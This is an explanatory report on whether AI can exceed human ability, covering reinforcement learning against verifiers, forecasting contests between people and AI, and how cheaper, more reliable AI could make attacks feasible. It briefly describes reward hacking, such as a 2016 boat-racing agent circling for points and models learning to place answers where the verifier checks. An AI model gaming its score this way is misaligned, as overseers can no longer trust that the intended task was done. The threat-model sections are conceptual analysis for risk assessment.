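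5. The next search starts from the improved network, so it usually finds better moves than the last one did.

In step 4, the training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ,

plus a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. Here *z* is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), *v* is the network's estimate of it, *π*ₐ is the probability that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*ₐ is the network's own first guess. The formula does not refer to human play anywhere, so the program has no reason to stop improving when it reaches human level. Self-play also supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, which a lone prodigy in a village chess club never gets.

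The loop needs an exact simulation of the task, an unambiguous result and a very large number of games that each take little computation. Even then it can leave gaps in the program's skill, because the program practises only on positions that its own play leads to. The amateurish programs that defeat KataGo exploit such a gap.

A further problem with language is the number of possible answers. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, thousands of times in a single answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model starting from scratch would almost never find a correct solution among so many possibilities. It has to imitate people first, which gives it a reasonable chance of success but may also keep it close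 to what people already do.

### Reinforcement learning against a verifier

Many tasks have no opponent, but some have a verifier that can take the place of the game's result. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or a set of tests for a programming task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result as the reward in training.

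In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight. The verifier gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then adjusts the model in proportion to these numbers, making the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

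The method can, in principle, go beyond its human examples because a correct answer earns the full reward whether or not any person would have reached it the same way. But it can only reinforce what the model has already produced. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where a new idea would be most valuable.

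### Wider knowledge and more computation

No person can read everything. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described effects of fish oil on the blood, and another described the blood of patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He inferred that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, which no paper had proposed, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea. A model trained on both groups of papers has at least the information needed for an inference like Swanson's.

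Abreu and colleagues tested two ways of pooling knowledge, again with fictional facts. In the easier one, somebody knows the answer and the model has to learn whom to believe. Each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but wrote mostly about the ones they knew. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect. It did worse when the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't understand, as people often do on the internet.

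The harder way resembles Swanson's discovery. One expert knows the first half of an answer, another knows the second half, and nobody knows both. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that didn't combine the two halves. When it could write down the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, and an expert already knew each half of every answer in their test. A team with the right members could also have combined the halves. The model saves the work of guessing who should be on that team and assembling it.

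The last way of surpassing people is to use more computation on each problem, through longer reasoning or more attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, solved an average of 10.2% of a set of competition problems when given one attempt at each. With 256 attempts at each problem and no further training, it solved 69.1% of them at least once. To reach that 69.1% in practice, the system would need a verifier to pick out the right answers.

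### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Since a model can often solve a problem occasionally before RLVR training, researchers disagree about whether the training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. They mostly argue about it in terms of pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

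pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they make *n* attempts (with *n* at least *k*), count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With ten attempts and two correct ones, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The overall score is the average of this value across all problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

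Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematical models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is small by current standards. On single attempts the trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained ("base") models caught up and usually overtook them. In a longer training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the two measures moved in opposite directions on test problems:

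| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. A base model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school arithmetic set. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR. Training on solutions from a stronger model exceeded that limit.

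The finding is less of a barrier than it may look, because a base model's limit is not the same as the limit of human performance. The finding also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. A solution counts as "already in the base model" if it appears within a few hundred attempts, so one that turns up once in a million attempts would count as absent.

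Later work mostly accepts the measurements and disputes what they mean. Cai and colleagues mention earlier studies with more optimistic results; some scored the reasoning as well as the answer, and another trained for longer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training almost guarantees a fall in pass@256. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, a reasonable guess for *p* is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More practice on that problem can't improve the score, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which reduces its success on other problems. In their experiment, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

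They also followed individual problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The model learned to solve some of these during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Their version of the method penalises wrong answers even if the whole group is wrong, so it avoids the zeros that Cai and colleagues describe. An improved method based on this idea raised pass@256 on a 2025 competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of thirty. On their other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. These results are stronger evidence that training can avoid destroying ability than that it creates much new ability.

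*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to borderline problems, which the base model solves only rarely. Training uses only a handful of attempts at each problem. If they all miss the rare correct approach, training commits the model to a wrong one. The paper proposes a remedy that protects the rare solutions, but does not claim that the remedy finds new ones.

Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding a teacher. They located the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied ordinary RLVR, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger teacher can extend a model's range. It is less helpful for explaining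 how the best system in the world could improve, since that system has no stronger teacher.

A model's tools may matter more than the people it learns from. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, both solved 84.

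The margin of four is small. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third model, which copied expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. The model that explored for itself solved nine questions that the copying model missed, and missed only one that the copying model solved. A split like that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. At least on this task, models learned more from practice with feedback than from expert examples.

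One of the newest experiments gives mixed evidence on whether RLVR creates new ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also planted errors in the model's working and measured how well its internal activity registered them. This measure hardly changed during training, so they concluded that RLVR had sharpened existing ability. But by the test that Yue and colleagues used, the rise in pass@256 is, if anything, evidence of new ability. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because that rise amounts to about three problems out of 128 and the first stage they examined came after RLVR had already begun.

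The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier" in long chains of reasoning. If each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, a chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability *s*^*m*. At 95% per step, a 200-step solution works about once in 28,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would find it less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 13% of the time, and 256 attempts would almost certainly find it. The model can now solve a problem that no realistic number of attempts would have solved before, without learning any new kind of step. Errors matter less in real reasoning, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but better reliability on short tasks can still give a model a new ability on long ones.

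On balance, ordinary RLVR seems to make small models reliable at problems they previously solved only occasionally, while adding a few new successes and losing some old ones. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest models, whose developers use far more training, longer tasks and more tools. Those models have produced results that no person had reached, such as those in mathematics in 2026, but the results don't show how much RLVR contributed.

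### Where the feedback fails

Search, self-play and RLVR all improve a system by telling it which attempts were better, so they are only as good as that feedback.

A verifier may accept wrong answers. Suppose a fraction *p* of the attempts is right, and the verifier accepts every right attempt but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are right is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

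If half the attempts are right and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, 99% of what it accepts is correct. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. The verifier therefore has to be most accurate on the hardest problems, where a system might surpass people. A proof checker can be that accurate, but tests that cover only some of what a program should do often can't.

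A verifier may also reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues found that some apparent errors in mathematics were only errors of presentation. When they accepted any correct answer that appeared in a marked box, the base model's scores rose on every test. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short period of RLVR therefore probably comes from the model learning to put its answer where the verifier checks for it.

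A system trained to maximise a score can learn to score highly without doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. Stronger optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely, because a better optimiser is also better at finding flaws in the scoring.

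Slow feedback is a more basic obstacle. The training runs of Chen and colleagues used about 1.1 million graded attempts (140 steps, 1,024 problems per step, eight answers per problem). With a hundred checks running at once, grading them all takes a little over three hours if each check takes a second, and about 220 years if each takes a week. Training in a slower field would have to use far fewer attempts and learn more from each, as human scientists do, so the comparison shows only that this particular method would not transfer.

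These conditions suggest which harmful tasks the methods suit. The experiments above covered mathematics, programming, visual reasoning and document search, so the following table is an inference from how the methods work:

| Task | How soon the result comes | How clear it is | Room for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software that the attacker can copy | Seconds to hours | Usually clear | Almost unlimited |
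| Breaking into a live network | Minutes to weeks | Success is clear, the reason for failure often isn't | Limited, because a replica may differ and defenders may notice |
| Changing people's beliefs | Minutes for a reply, months for a lasting change | Noisy | Moderate, on volunteers or simulated people |
| Laboratory work with biological or chemical materials | Days to months | Often ambiguous | Little, because every attempt uses materials, equipment and skilled labour |

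Software comes closest to a game because an attacker can run thousands of copies of a program, see at once whether an attempt made it malfunction, and start again from the same state. But some flaws cause no malfunction. If an online shop lets customers use the same discount twice, the program is running as written, and only someone who knows what the owner intended can tell that this is a flaw.

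Laboratory work is at the other end. An experiment may fail because the idea was wrong, a sample was contaminated or someone's technique was poor, and the result alone often doesn't show which. Computer models can predict some results in seconds, but they are weak verifiers, and a system trained against one may learn to exploit its errors, like the boat in the lagoon. Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow much faster.

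Averaging and pooling can work without a verifier if there is enough good writing by people who know the subject. In laboratory fields, then, it should be easier for AI to surpass any single specialist in breadth and consistency than to discover what no specialist knows.

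## Which tasks have a limit near human level?

Good feedback can improve a system only up to the best performance the task allows. On some tasks, that limit may be barely above what the best people already achieve, in which case AI can add little except speed and low cost.

### What sets a task ceiling

Some outcomes are random. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so a supercomputer has no advantage over a child. Long-range weather is similar. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow into large ones. If errors doubled every two days, for example, instruments twice as precise would extend a useful forecast by only two days.

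Some tasks have a limit because the answer already exists but the information needed to find it is missing. A poker player can't see the other hands, so she will misjudge some of them however well she reasons. This kind of limit rises when someone supplies the missing information.

Computational hardness is a different kind of limit, because the information is available but nobody can work out the answer in time. Encryption depends on this. A modern cipher may use a secret key of 128 binary digits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 5 trillion years, on average, to find the right one. A cipher is considered sound when nobody knows a method much faster than trying every key, and greater intelligence helps only if it leads to such a method.

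Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the encryption in common use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one that would let a large quantum computer break most of the public-key encryption then in use. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI announced in October 2026, if it holds, is another reason for caution about unproved limits. But intruders usually get around encryption by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, which a larger key does not prevent.

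Physical experiments take time, which limits how quickly anyone can learn from them. Suppose a researcher spends 5 days planning an experiment and 30 days waiting for the result. An AI system that plans instantly would cut the cycle from 35 days to 30, making it only about 1.17 times as fast. It could save much more time by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer, but it would still have to wait for each result.

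These limits apply to both people and machines, but people may already be near them on tasks where the useful information is easy to gather and use.

### The case that people are already close

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this has happened on many tasks. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their view of human limits is part of the essay's main argument, which is that AI will change society roughly as electricity did, profoundly but over decades, because organisations and people adapt slowly.

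"AI as Normal Technology" argues that games give misleading intuitions about how far AI can surpass people. Computers far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Most work does not require such speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the overall system.

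Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the usual comparison between AI and an unaided human. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

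That comparison can make the claim true by definition, since a team that uses the same AI can copy its answers. It is also the wrong comparison for a threat assessor, because the threat has grown if a fraudster with AI can do something that no fraudster could do before, whether the ability is credited to the AI or to the fraudster.

Their concrete predictions are better, because they allow the human side only simple tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. On many others, they think, irreducible error is high and human performance is already close to the limit. They make two predictions:

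- On forecasting, AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events, such as elections. They mean this particularly of teams, and especially of teams with simple automated tools.
- On persuasion, AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own self-interest.

They add that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time) and limited patience in persuasion. The condition about self-interest also matters, because people usually lose nothing by changing a stated opinion. A proper test of the persuasion prediction therefore needs subjects who stand to lose something. They give no date for either prediction.

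### The replies

The main published reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, who expect AI to advance very quickly. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place the limit at the human level. They argue that someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Someone writing in 2010 would have picked individual "superforecasters", the small group whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their exceptional records, and someone writing in 2020 would have picked unassisted teams of them. Each supposed limit was surpassed by better people or better methods. Alexander and his colleagues concede, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

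The AI Futures Project makes a similar reply about the pace of experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that AlphaZero learned chess in hours while self-driving cars took over two decades, because nobody could safely put millions of bad drivers on the road. But a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a learner evidently doesn't need decades of data. The AI Futures Project concludes that self-driving took so long because AI learned inefficiently from each example, and that this efficiency could improve, even past the human level. This seems right about driving, where experience is plentiful. The argument helps less when the crucial experiment takes a year and nobody has done it yet.

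In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply had misread them as claiming that the irreducible error of forecasting is fixed. They think it depends on the data, so better polling makes better election forecasts possible, and that AI may help people improve too. But they argue that huge amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly everything useful from the available data.

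The history of forecasting is decent evidence against the claim that today's best performance is the limit. It is weaker evidence against the more careful claim that AI won't get far ahead of human performance, which may itself keep rising. The disagreement is about whether AI can extract much more from the same public information than a well-equipped human team can.

### When is an error irreducible?

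The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, helps to make this precise. Let *f* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(*f* − *o*)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens with probability *p*, the forecaster gets (1 − *f*)² with probability *p* and *f*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is

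*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p* − 2*pf* + *f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. No forecaster can reduce the term *p*(1 − *p*), because it doesn't depend on the forecast. If *p* is 0.7, the best possible forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22.

Now suppose these forecasts are about whether a commuter's train will be on time. Half of days are dry and half are wet, and the train is on time on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, or 70% overall. Someone who checks the weather can forecast 90% on dry days and 50% on wet ones. Their expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on dry days and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on wet days, an average of 0.17. The limit is still 0.21 for someone who doesn't know the weather, but knowing it lowers the limit to 0.17.

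So "irreducible" always means irreducible given a particular set of information. In general, new information lowers the limit by the variance of the probabilities it leads to. Here those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, each 0.2 away from the average, so the limit falls by 0.2², or 0.04.

AI systems can probably lower the limit in this way because they read so much. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes a system that interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and, another time, followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A human team could have found the same public information, but few teams would spend that much effort on a single question. People do have the advantage of being able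 to telephone someone or go and look.

The formula also shows why small differences in skill are hard to detect. The scores of the forecasters who say 70% and 60% differ by only 0.01 on average, but on any one question the 60% forecaster may do better by 0.13 or worse by 0.07. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Most comparisons between people and AI have used far fewer questions.

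### How much headroom might there be?

Nobody can calculate the task ceiling for world events the way one can for seven-piece chess endings, but a 2010 study co-written by the computer scientist Daniel Reeves suggests that it may be low. According to Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, the study found that betting markets predicted American football games only about 3% better than a simple statistical model, and film takings only about 6% better. If thousands of people with money at stake improved so little on the model, there may have been little room for improvement.

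Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a certain winner. Reeves and his co-authors had already looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the market's typical error was still 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the simple model. But sport does seem unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose questions are mostly about politics, economics and technology, professional forecasters improve on naive guessing by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets.

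Alexander roughly estimates how good AI could become, assuming that it improves on the best humans by about as much as earlier advances in forecasting or chess improved on what came before. On questions where a market of skilled forecasters says 50%, his hypothetical best AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62% to the events that end up happening. If that AI were well calibrated, its expected Brier score would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. This would be useful to an investor but far from perfect foresight. He admits that the estimates involve a lot of guesswork, some of it by AI, and puts the chance that AI ends up far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

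### ForecastBench

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compared two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. At that time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

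Both scores come from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. By July 2026 the institute thought the gap had closed. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

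Failing to find a difference between two groups is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that it is unfair to compare improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts.

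A more basic problem is that the forecasters see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalyses the results using ForecastBench's scale for market questions, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's standard models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored about 71. A high score on these questions may therefore owe more to the human traders who set the price than to the system's own judgement. The same applies to the superforecasters' scores, since they also saw the price.

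Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively. The data are far too limited to establish which of the two is better, since the gap between them is only about 0.005, only 57 of the humans' market questions have been resolved, and the AI systems answered different ones.

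The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should update the old human baseline. It does not appear to have published results by the start of December.

### People against AI on the same questions

Metaculus runs regular contests in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. This design avoids the main weaknesses of ForecastBench. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

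Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the contest that ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters faced the ten best AI forecasting programs ("bots") on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each side's forecasts were combined into one team forecast. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.37 points to a win of 4.87, so the result may have been luck. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the individual rankings, though Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because individual rankings depend more on luck.

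The next contest was closer still. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points, and this time only four of the ten beat every bot. These are the bots' results in all the contests so far:

| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
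| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of 0 would be a tie. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests, but not in either of the 2026 contests. Nearly all the improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change over the summer could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether progress continued or levelled off.

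An AI did win the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered events at most four months ahead. Entrants also earned points for staying closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favours a program that can check the news all day. Before the cup ended, Telling the Future had compared tournament successes like this to exhibition matches.

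Profits from betting might be better evidence of headroom, since they require forecasts better than the market's. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is the sixth-best return in the site's history, so we would also expect to hear about it if many people were gambling and a few got lucky.

### Questions that contests rarely ask

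The contest questions are mostly about whether something will happen within a few months. Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option rather than another. A town council, for instance, might ask whether shops would lose trade if it built a bypass.

According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. In 2026, experts at the institute were preparing a new test. They expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Checking whether a forecast is right about the cause of an outcome is even harder, because nobody can run the same year twice. To get around this, the institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see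 what follows. AI forecasts of events decades ahead are largely untested because not enough time has passed to check them.

Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Earlier in 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year. If forecasters had already reached the irreducible limit, their errors should not keep going in the same direction. A consistent bias belongs in the (*f* − *p*)² term, which a better forecaster could reduce. But advances in different areas of AI tend to happen at the same time, so the many misses may amount to one large miss, which would be much weaker evidence of bias.

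### How far has the prediction held?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because nobody has shown AI to be meaningfully better than a trained human team. But this is weak evidence of a limit near human level. AI was clearly worse than the professionals in mid-2025 and roughly equal to them a year later, and we would expect to see this whether AI was about to stop at the human level or about to pass it.

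The tests also don't quite match the prediction. They mix geopolitics with company results, sport and science, so an AI might be strong overall and still weak on wars and elections. But top human forecasters now use AI for research, which gives them more help than the "simple automated tools" in the prediction, so a team without that help might already be losing to AI.

Some evidence supports the claim that irreducible error keeps all forecasters near the human level. Betting markets improved little on simple models in the sports and film study, and hardly anyone beats the market price on ForecastBench. But forecasting errors about AI progress and the amount of public information that human teams leave unread suggest that better forecasts are possible. Forecasting probably has some room for improvement beyond the human level, but much less than chess does.

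Even if AI could not produce better work than the best humans, it would be faster and cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that human superforecasters may charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation that could previously afford one careful forecast a month can now buy hundreds.

If the bots' scores in the next few Metaculus contests stay close to zero while the models behind them keep improving, that will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed limit on forecast quality. If the bots start to win by about the 20 points they lost by in mid-2025, it will be very hard to defend the claim that the limit applies to forecasting in general. A contest restricted to geopolitical questions would be a fairer test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

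## How does greater capability make an infeasible attack feasible?

AI forecasters now roughly match the best people at a small fraction of the cost. For some attacks, such a fall in cost would matter more than any gain in quality. A bank vault, for instance, may be safe because no thief can open the lock, because drilling takes longer than the time between the guard's rounds, or because the drill costs more than the cash inside. A thief who becomes better at opening locks overcomes only the first of these obstacles.

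### What stops an attack

At least six constraints can put an attack out of reach, and different kinds of superhuman performance remove different ones:

| Constraint | How it stops the attack | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nobody the attacker can recruit is good enough at some step | Quality |
| Labour | The work needs more people than the attacker has | Scale |
| Time | The opportunity ends before people can finish | Speed |
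| Coordination | Many people would have to act together without mistakes or leaks | Scale and reliability |
| Communication | Nobody can send instructions to the place where the decisions arise | Software that can decide on the spot |
| Money | The attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker | Mostly speed and scale, which lower the cost of each attempt |

Only the skill constraint requires better quality, and even then the AI may only need to be better than the people this attacker can recruit. The communication constraint doesn't require superhuman performance of any kind. No person can take the software's place inside a computer with no outside connection, so a mediocre program may be enough if it can run there.

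Sandbrink (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes and has probably hindered terrorist groups too. A few people directing many copies of an AI system would have far fewer colleagues to recruit, pay and trust, although the copies might all make the same mistake.

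### Infeasible for one attacker or for everyone

Some attacks are beyond a lone amateur but well within reach of a government agency. Others are beyond everyone. In the earlier notation, *r* is the level that an attack requires and *h* is the best that any person or team has shown. Let *h*ᵢ be the best that attacker *i* can manage with the people available. If

*h*ᵢ < *r* ≤ *h*,

some experts can already do it, and an AI system that brings attacker *i* up to *r* lowers barriers. If *h* < *r*, no expert can do it, and an AI system that reaches *r* raises the harm ceiling.

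The distinction comes from Sandbrink's 2023 article. He expected language models mainly to make existing capabilities available to more people, and specialised biological design tools to raise the ceiling on what the most capable groups could do. His diagram shows that the two together would give more people access to a higher ceiling. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time. He also expected the two to merge, since language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. The distinction is therefore more useful for classifying the effects of AI than the systems themselves.

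Lowering barriers can be dangerous even if it adds no new kind of harm. Suppose one person in a million wants to commit a certain attack, and this desire is unrelated to skill. If 1,000 people are able to carry it out, the expected number who also want to is 0.001. If AI raises the number of able people to a million, the expected number rises to 1.

An AI system can raise the harm ceiling without doing better work than an expert. A competent con artist can win the trust of one lonely pensioner over a few weeks, but no gang has enough staff to do this with a million pensioners at once. An AI system that could do this would make possible more total harm than any group of experts could cause, even if it were only as persuasive as an average con artist in each conversation.

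### Reliability over many steps

Many attacks succeed only if every step in a long series succeeds. If each of *m* independent steps succeeds with probability *s*, the attack succeeds with probability *s*^*m*. An attacker who gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step attack only 3.4% of the time (0.9^32). At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. This small improvement at each step makes the attacker about 21 times more likely to finish.

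Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

*m* = ln 0.5 / ln *s*.

If every step of an attack must succeed, an attacker has about a 50% chance of completing 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the attacker can complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success. An assessor who tested only single steps might see scores rise from 99% to 99.9% and conclude that little had changed.

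The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that nobody corrects mistakes, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models depart from these assumptions. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step, but among those that answered without reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the models did worse after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Planting false answers in the record lowered later accuracy further. Models that reasoned before answering were not thrown off by earlier mistakes in this way, and GPT-5, released in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

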